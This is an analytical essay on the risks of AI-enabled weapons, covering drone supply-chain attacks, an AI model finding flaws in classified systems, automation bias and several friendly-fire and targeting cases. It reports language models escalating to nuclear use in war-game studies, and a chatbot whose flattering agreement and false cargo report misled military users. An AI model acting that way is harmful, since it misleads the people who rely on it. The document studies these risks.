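Manufacturers continue to update a weapon's software after delivery. An attacker who breaks into an update server can offer malicious code to every customer at once, and customers have good reason to trust a file from the manufacturer. The code can do harm without reaching the drone if it infects the ground-control software. That software plans the flights and may send orders with the correct keys, so an intruder there might not have to break the radio link. An attacker can also replace the model file. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include altered weights and malicious add-ons among the dangers of a model's supply chain, and recommend digital signatures that let a customer detect tampering.

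In late October 2026 attackers breached Quantum Systems, a German company that supplies reconnaissance drones to Ukraine. The company told customers that its update server had distributed a malicious file for QBase, its ground-control and mission-planning software, according to an unnamed source in a Financial Times report relayed by Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*. Two other sources said the German army had stopped using the company's drones as a precaution, which kept it out of a recent exercise.

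On 12 November, Quantum Systems confirmed the attack and blamed unnamed "hostile actors", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms* (2026). It said it had contained the threat and its drones were safe to operate. Germany's defence ministry did not comment on the reported grounding, according to wallstreet-online's *Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff* (2026). The company's newer products include a surveillance drone with onboard AI, but none of these accounts links the attack to it.

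The company confirmed a cyberattack, but the accounts of the malicious file and the grounding come from unnamed sources. None of the reports claims that the attackers controlled a drone or establishes whether any customer installed the file. If the sources are right, the attack still put German drones out of use for a time. An enemy can put a weapon out of use without taking it over if the owner stops trusting the software and grounds the weapon.

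### Does AI help the attacker?

AI can make some of these attacks easier. Burbano and colleagues, for instance, used a language model to suggest the wording for their signs. More importantly, AI models have become good at finding software flaws, including the kind that would let an intruder into an update server or a control station.

In June 2026 an unnamed American official told the Associated Press (AP) that Mythos, an Anthropic model with tightly limited access, had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive and secure government computer systems. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carries the AP report. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies ran the tests together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. The official said Mythos found some of the flaws within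 hours but could not necessarily have exploited them that quickly.

Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a Senate hearing on 11 June. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner's remark is second-hand and the AP's account rests on one anonymous official, so neither is strong evidence. Warner also described the tool breaking into systems, whereas the AP's account describes it finding vulnerabilities, which is possible without breaking in.

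This was an authorised test, not a hostile breach, as Constantin (2026) also points out in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. Testers may receive access or documents that an enemy would have to steal, and they don't necessarily have to avoid detection. The AP report doesn't specify what access these testers had or identify any weapon among the systems. An enemy with a similar model would still have to reach a network behind an air gap, turn the flaw into a working attack and then find a route from that network to a weapon.

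Restricting Mythos may not keep such abilities from attackers for long. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the government that Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift an order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work.

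Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they must then repair them without breaking anything. In October 2026 American agencies told organisations to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, or take the affected systems offline. The following month the NSA's internal network for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure to the urgent repairs, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA described it as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance".

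Weapons are probably at a disadvantage in this race. A website's owner can install a repair within days, but a repair to a weapon's software has to pass through the Pentagon's slow approval process, and rushing it could cause an accident. AI would help defenders most if they used it to search for flaws before the weapon reached the troops, but they may not have access to the best models. On the day of the AP report, the New York Times reported that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

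## Can a weapon go wrong without an attacker?

A weapon can attack the wrong target even if nobody has tampered with it. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers in 2007. Those weapons were automated but didn't use machine learning. Public reports about newer AI-enabled weapons mostly describe less deadly faults, such as stalled boats and crashed drones. But a targeting fault in a large fleet could do far more harm before anyone stopped it.

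### Three causes of malfunction

A weapon may encounter conditions unlike those in its training or test data. Scharre (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computers shut down. The date line's location was well known, but the tests had missed its effect on the software.

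Models that learn from examples can fail in stranger ways. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that image-recognition models mistook patterns that looked like static or wavy lines for animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but a high confidence score still doesn't mean that a model has seen anything similar before.

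Parts that work well separately can also fail together. For example, a drone might fly into a hill because one program reports height above sea level while another expects height above the ground. Engineers can't test every combination, since a weapon with 50 two-position switches has about a million billion possible settings. Testing also misses some ordinary coding mistakes. The lowest error rate Scharre gives for rigorously tested software is one mistake in 10,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines of code, would still have about 2,000 mistakes.

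Finally, operators can misunderstand what the machine is doing. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. The aircraft was flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots recognised that they had lost the speed readings. But they kept misreading the aircraft's behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames poor displays and automation whose workings the pilots couldn't see.

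### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them in software and fires missiles at the hostile ones. During the invasion of Iraq, it was used to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The electronic system meant to identify the aircraft as friendly failed. The Patriot crew accepted the software's label and fired, killing both airmen. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Register (2004) reported that a British report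 criticised inexperienced American troops' reliance on technology and said they lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

The Army then kept its Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April one battery showed an incoming ballistic missile. Scharre says there was no missile and the signal probably came from electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in auto-fire mode and launched at once. Patriot fire brought down a nearby American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

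Investigators could not explain why the aircraft was hit. Scharre suggests that the missile's own seeker may have locked on to it by chance. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a simpler account, in which the software misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. In Scharre's account, the accident involved both unforeseen interference and an operator who didn't know or had forgotten what "ready" would do.

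The Army had also trained Patriot's crews to trust the software, which suits a war in which dozens of missiles may arrive together. But in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so more than four in five alarms would have been false.

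The Board considered Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence, since it probably stopped all nine missiles. But two of the American units' 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, found that operational tests had already shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training, largely rote drills, did not include the warnings.

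### The Oerlikon accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007, eight South African anti-aircraft guns (twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikons) stood in a row, 20 metres apart, for a live-fire exercise against ground targets. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the row in under a second, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave this account to parliament (Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*).

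Early press reports were more alarming. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty. But according to Lekota, the crews had set the guns to manual mode, so they aimed the barrels themselves and clamped them in place. In electric mode, a computer would have kept the barrels within preset boundaries.

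A board of inquiry later found that a mechanical connection to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono's *Lekota* (2008) reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. The board and the police both ruled out a software fault, but Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) quotes a defence IT executive who was sure someone had been negligent and thought the gun lacked its end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a set arc. Under Lekota's successor, an opposition party was still demanding the board's full report, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

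The Oerlikon accident is weak evidence about AI, because a broken part turned the gun and no software chose a target. A better recognition model wouldn't have helped, but a physical stop might have. The accident is more useful as an example of the dangers of speed and shared faults, because nobody can intervene in a burst that lasts less than a second, and a defect in one gun may exist in many others of the same design.

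The Patriot losses are more relevant to AI weapons because a learned model would also have to pick out a few enemies among thousands of friends, and its crew would need to know when not to trust it. Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules, so they could at least read the rule that confused an aircraft with a missile. A learned model contains no such rule, and although its developers can retrain it on more pictures of the aircraft it got wrong, they then have to check that it hasn't become worse at something else. Hawley (2017) also draws lessons for more autonomous weapons from Patriot's history.

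### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully predict. The systems are also "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time to react. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

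His main example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The backup pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had planned for all of them happening at once. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

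Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic. They point to groups that run dangerous systems for years with few accidents because their staff train hard, expect failures and learn from near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction. In the following 40 years it lost one submarine, the USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

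Scharre accepts that SUBSAFE worked but doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to autonomous weapons, since even other countries' submarine fleets have not matched it. A small submarine fleet also changes slowly, whereas an army may buy thousands of drones and update their software every few weeks.

Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a long period without accidents doesn't contradict it. The high-reliability view has a similar weakness if its supporters can blame every accident on poor discipline. The Patriot losses give some support to both views. Better discipline might have saved the Tornado, since the Army knew that the software misclassified aircraft and that the identification system performed poorly. The F/A-18 loss, as Scharre describes it, fits Perrow's theory better, because the launch required the combination of a false signal, a switch to "ready"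 and the auto-fire setting.

Discipline probably reduces accidents a great deal but doesn't eliminate them. It also depends on managers hearing what engineers know. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 flights later. Perrow advised weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of an alternative and, in some cases, giving the system up.

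### Drone boats and other recent tests

The public record of AI-enabled weapons is short and comes largely from journalists. In May 2025, more than a dozen of Anduril's drone boats failed and stopped in the water during a Navy exercise off California. Sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. A mechanical problem also damaged the engine of Fury, the company's uncrewed jet fighter. Ukraine's security service found that Anduril's Altius loitering drones crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024.

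Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development, that its engineers are making progress and that the incidents don't point to underlying flaws. This is a reasonable answer for the boats, because the Navy runs exercises partly to find faults before equipment is used in war. It is less convincing for Altius, which failed after soldiers had taken it into combat.

A faulty weapon can still cause a collision after it stops, even though stopping is usually the safest thing for it to do. In another Navy test off California, in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another drone boat hit its side and flew over its deck. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. OODA Loop's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* cites a Reuters report for this account.

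Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention. An unnamed source told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both incidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. If so, both are examples of parts failing to work together. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

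Reuters verified a video of Anduril's Ghost X drone spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany in early 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem.

None of these accounts describes an AI model choosing the wrong target. They also omit the number of successful tests, so readers can't calculate a failure rate, and even a long run of successes might be too short to rule out a rare fault. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the Navy will need to adapt its tactics as it learns what the boats can and can't do. That is sensible, provided the lessons reach the crews, which didn't happen with Patriot.

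### Harm before anyone can intervene

Scharre argues that the main danger of autonomous weapons is how much harm a faulty one can do before a person stops it. He compares the American HARM missile, which flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar its crew has chosen, with the Harpy, a loitering munition that can search a wide area for radars for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault and mistook civilian equipment for enemy radars, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target, but it could destroy only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

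A simple formula captures much of this argument:

wrongful engagements = units × rate × time to stop

Suppose a faulty drone attacks a wrong target once every two hours on average, and its operators need 12 minutes to stop it. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 1 drone × 0.5 attacks per hour × 0.2 hours, or 0.1. If a hundred drones in use have the same fault and all of them are stopped after 12 minutes, the expected number is 10. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the drones have enough targets and ammunition, but it shows why the size of the fleet matters as much as the quality of each drone.

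Different soldiers may judge the same situation differently, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make an identical error at once, whereas machines running identical software can. Suppose each of the hundred drones has a 1% chance of developing the fault. If the faults are independent, about one drone fails on a typical mission, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.1. If the drones share one program, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail, which leads to ten wrongful attacks. The long-run average is the same in both cases, but the shared fault concentrates the harm in one disaster, and an army that looked only at average accident rates would miss this.

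The time needed to stop a faulty weapon includes the time to notice the fault, understand it and get an order to the weapon. Scharre points out that designers must decide whether a weapon that loses its radio link may attack only targets a person has already approved, may also defend itself, or may keep looking for new targets. A weapon that keeps looking may not stop until its fuel or ammunition runs out.

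Autonomy can also reduce the error rate, and the United States argues that it can reduce civilian harm. But a weapon that has half the error rate and takes ten times as long to stop would still be expected to make five times as many wrongful attacks once a fault appeared. On the other hand, a missile defence that waits for a person may fire too late to save the ship. When Scharre wrote, at least 30 countries had defences with automatic modes, which he considers valuable. These defences mostly protect crewed ships and bases, where someone can physically switch them off. His case is strongest against weapons that search for targets over a wide area without a link to their operators.

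Scharre also uses Patriot to defend human control, arguing that people failed to prevent either loss but stopped the batteries before more accidents happened. This is plausible, but the F/A-18 was lost after the Army had put its batteries on standby, so the first attempt to contain the problem didn't fully work.

### When both sides automate

Two automated systems can make a crisis worse even if each follows its instructions correctly. Suppose two rival navies send armed drones to patrol the same strait. One side's software responds to a radar lock by jamming the radar, and the other's treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires. The first side's drones then fire back. Neither navy could have tested for this, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

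Scharre describes another friendly-fire incident in Iraq the day after the Tornado loss, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy missile battery and destroyed the radar, but nobody died. Although a person fired, he was responding to an automated signal and had very little time to check it.

Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* warns that autonomous weapons could also be destabilising when they work as intended. Small or stealthy drones might threaten another country's nuclear forces or command systems with a surprise attack. A government that feared such an attack would have less time to decide whether a warning was real.

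Scharre compares fast interaction between competing systems to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. American regulators found that an automated program had made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and that high-frequency trading programs had then driven prices down further. Other researchers dispute how much each factor contributed, and in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But regulators and researchers broadly agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

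The biggest difference is that a stock market has a regulator. Exchanges now use "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 these tripped more than 1,000 times. Nobody can pause a war for both sides. A strike also can't be reversed, whereas share prices can recover. In other respects the analogy exaggerates the danger. Trading programs interact constantly and can send thousands of orders in seconds, but drones have to travel, carry limited ammunition and usually need permission to fire. An escalation between drones would probably take minutes or hours, which leaves the two governments some time to talk by telephone, though this would help only if they were willing to believe each other.

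On 26 September 1983, during a tense period of the Cold War, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have ordered a counterattack if he had passed on the warning.

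## Does human approval keep people in control?

Petrov could reject the alarm in 1983 because he had his own idea of what a real attack would look like. People who approve an AI system's output keep control only if they can find its mistakes in a similar way. Many can't, because they have too little time or see only the evidence the software shows them. In one recent experiment, future American officers were fairly good at resisting wrong advice from an AI. Events in the field have been less encouraging. In 2026, American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship when officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

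### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did when they accepted the software's label for the British Tornado. It can also make them miss something because the system gave no alert. A guard who trusts a camera to report intruders may stop watching the screen.

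Suppose software marks a house as a weapons store and an analyst has to approve the label. In 20 seconds she can confirm that the coordinates fall on a house, and little else. More time helps only if she has evidence that didn't come from the software, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone who has been inside. She must also be free to refuse. If her commander expects 100 approvals by evening and demands an explanation only for refusals, she will probably approve the doubtful cases. She also needs to know how often the software is wrong about houses like this one, or she can't tell which labels to check more closely. American policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but an analyst's approval adds very little judgment without these conditions.

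A more accurate system can make its reviewers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This is probably because an analyst who finds no errors in 99 labels in a row stops checking.

The more accurate system may still be safer overall. Suppose one program makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 labels and its reviewers catch half of them, while another makes ten mistakes and its reviewers catch none. With the second program, ten mistakes remain after review instead of 100. But an army would be wrong to count the reviewers' approval in that case as a second safeguard, because they catch no mistakes.

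### Tests on the public and on cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

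Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When they received AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

These differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since the advice was often right. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5. The experiment therefore measures how willing people are to follow a machine better than it measures how often a trained observer would make a mistake by following it.

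Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

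People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate the distrust, because the cadets' trials seem to include some in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so keeping that answer didn't mean rejecting the advice. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44% of them, which gives about 519 trials with advice of any kind. The published total is 516.

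The result for wrong advice is still good evidence that soldiers don't inevitably defer to AI, but weaker evidence that military training is the reason. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, took the survey three years later, and were much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the public's 52%. They also took the 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, with no commander waiting for targets, so it doesn't show how they would do after reviewing 200 targets on a night shift.

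An AI that labels aircraft gives its user a short answer to accept or reject, whereas a chatbot also gives fluent reasons for its answer. Defense One (2026) reports that people using language models in research at Wharton spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew the model was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence. A chatbot might therefore make an analyst more certain of a mistaken hunch.

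### Looking for rare targets

Even a careful reviewer will struggle if the software searches a large population for a few people. Suppose a security service scans the records of 1,000,000 people for the 1,000 who belong to an armed group. The software flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

correct flags = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false flags = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of flags that are correct = 900 ÷ 10,890 ≈ 8%

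Eleven out of 12 flagged people don't belong to the group, even though the error rates look low. False flags outnumber correct ones because the software checks 999 people outside the group for every member. This is called the base-rate problem, and it also explains why most of Patriot's alarms could be false when almost all the aircraft in the sky are friendly.

One reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each flag would need about 60 hours to finish the list. At 20 minutes each, the work would take about 3,630 hours, or 90 people working for a week. Suppose those 90 people have evidence of their own and reject 80% of the false flags while keeping 95% of the correct ones. They would approve the flags on 855 members and 1,998 other people, so only 30% of the approved flags would be correct. Another check of the same quality would raise that share to about 67%, provided it used different evidence,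 because two people who read the same summary tend to make the same mistakes.

Searching a smaller group helps more. If other intelligence narrows the search to 20,000 people, 800 of whom are members, the same software produces 720 correct flags and 192 false ones, so 79% of its flags are correct. A commander therefore learns very little from a manufacturer's claim that a system is "99% accurate" until he knows whom it will search.

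### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call alleged that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to search Gaza's population for militants. Their account came from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender scored residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

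The officers also said that the army had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 10% of them wrong. If that rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. This 10% is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, so it isn't comparable with the 1% in the example above, which is the share of innocent people whom the software flagged. The 10% also depends on whom the army counted as a member when it checked.

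A former intelligence officer told +972 in 2023 that Gospel, the system for targeting buildings, had helped create a "mass assassination factory". The best evidence of its speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said on the record that a target-finding machine had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year. Unless the army added far more reviewers, each target must have received much less attention than before.

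The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. That rule and the officers' account could both be true, since an officer could spend only 20 seconds on the required examination.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders demanded before a strike. If so, the commanders may have known the error rate and accepted it. In that case they hadn't lost control of the system, whether or not their decision was lawful. The officers approving the names might still have had only nominal control. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one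 would do much to settle this, but they aren't public.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN that September, that the military had begun planning a response. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* cites CNN's sources as saying that armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air.

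The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst didn't notice, and used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, so commanders received a document that looked like any other, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out. Shortly before the boarding, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had written it, and stopped the operation.

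CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". A boarding would have caused a serious dispute, though China might have limited its response to protests.

Human checking failed when the analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion, and it didn't work until somebody examined the evidence behind the report. In between, several people probably assumed that someone else had checked the report, because military readers associate its format with checked intelligence. Labeling the cargo identification as a chatbot's might have prompted someone to examine the evidence before any aircraft took off.

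The late discovery should not be very reassuring. American officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation, so the next false report may not be checked. One source said the episode was not an isolated case. News stories about close calls cover only the errors that someone caught, so the public record can't show how often the last check works.

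Analysts made similar mistakes before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search in a Saudi port found none. Such mistakes are probably easier to make with AI, because an analyst who knows nothing about nuclear equipment can produce a professional-looking report on it without consulting a specialist. Several veteran officials told CNN that AI also increases the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily.

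That danger is greater in targeting, where there may be no boarding party to call back. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that another source told CNN there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. It killed more than 150 people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a Particle.news summary of other outlets' reports, puts the toll at 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

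Many critics immediately suspected AI, since the military was using it to find targets at great speed. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools such as Claude had sifted intelligence and flagged possible targets for commanders. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people instead. Some of these sources may have wanted to protect the programme, but the preliminary findings also point to an error that could have happened without AI. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on those findings told CNN that US Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that didn't show the school.

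The information needed to avoid the strike may have existed elsewhere in the military's files. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

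The public evidence doesn't show whether software proposed the school as a target or whether anyone checked the site before the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. He didn't say what those people looked at. If they checked the target against the same outdated record that had produced it, the check would not have caught the mistake.

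AI may also have contributed indirectly by speeding up the strikes, which left officers little time to check a satellite image for a new playground. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, though officers may have reviewed this site weeks earlier. Until investigators publish the target's history, the old data is the best-supported cause of the deaths, and AI's role is unproven.

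### When the machine is right

Using less AI would not necessarily have saved the school. Software could compare every proposed target with recent satellite pictures and public maps, and warn the staff when a building listed as military seems to have a playground. A person could do this too, but would struggle to check 1,000 targets a day. An analyst would lose only a few minutes to a false warning, whereas a false target can get people killed. The staff would still have to take the warnings seriously, which becomes harder if most of them are wrong.

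People have also caused disasters by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. A rule that the crew could fire only if they and the system both identified the aircraft as hostile might have prevented the attack. The same rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew agreed with the software.

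AI can also free people to check targets. Before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The comparison is mostly about speed and staffing, so it doesn't prove that Maven's targets were more accurate. But an army that saves this much labour could assign some of the people it frees to look for reasons not to strike. If it uses the savings only to strike more targets, each target will get less scrutiny.

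### Language models in war games

A national leader who consults a language model in a crisis has the same problem as the analyst, but with more at stake. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, designed an exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to explore how AI might affect decisions at the top of the American government. The institute thought an AI adviser was unlikely to replace members of the National Security Council, but could gain influence if the United States knew its adversaries had one too.

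Other researchers have let the models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model play the leaders of eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the copies chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models, all now far out of date, and three opening situations, one of them peaceful. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that had not been through safety training was the most violent.

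Newer models have not been reliably more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games. No model surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

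These games are a poor guide to a real crisis. A model may treat the exercise as fiction or as a contest to win, and nobody dies if it chooses badly. The researchers also chose the available actions and the rules for winning, and different choices might have produced calmer play. The models were not advising a person who could ask questions or refuse. The effect of the deadline is still a practical warning, because leaders are most likely to want quick advice when they have the least time to question it.

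## Could an AI agent act outside its orders?

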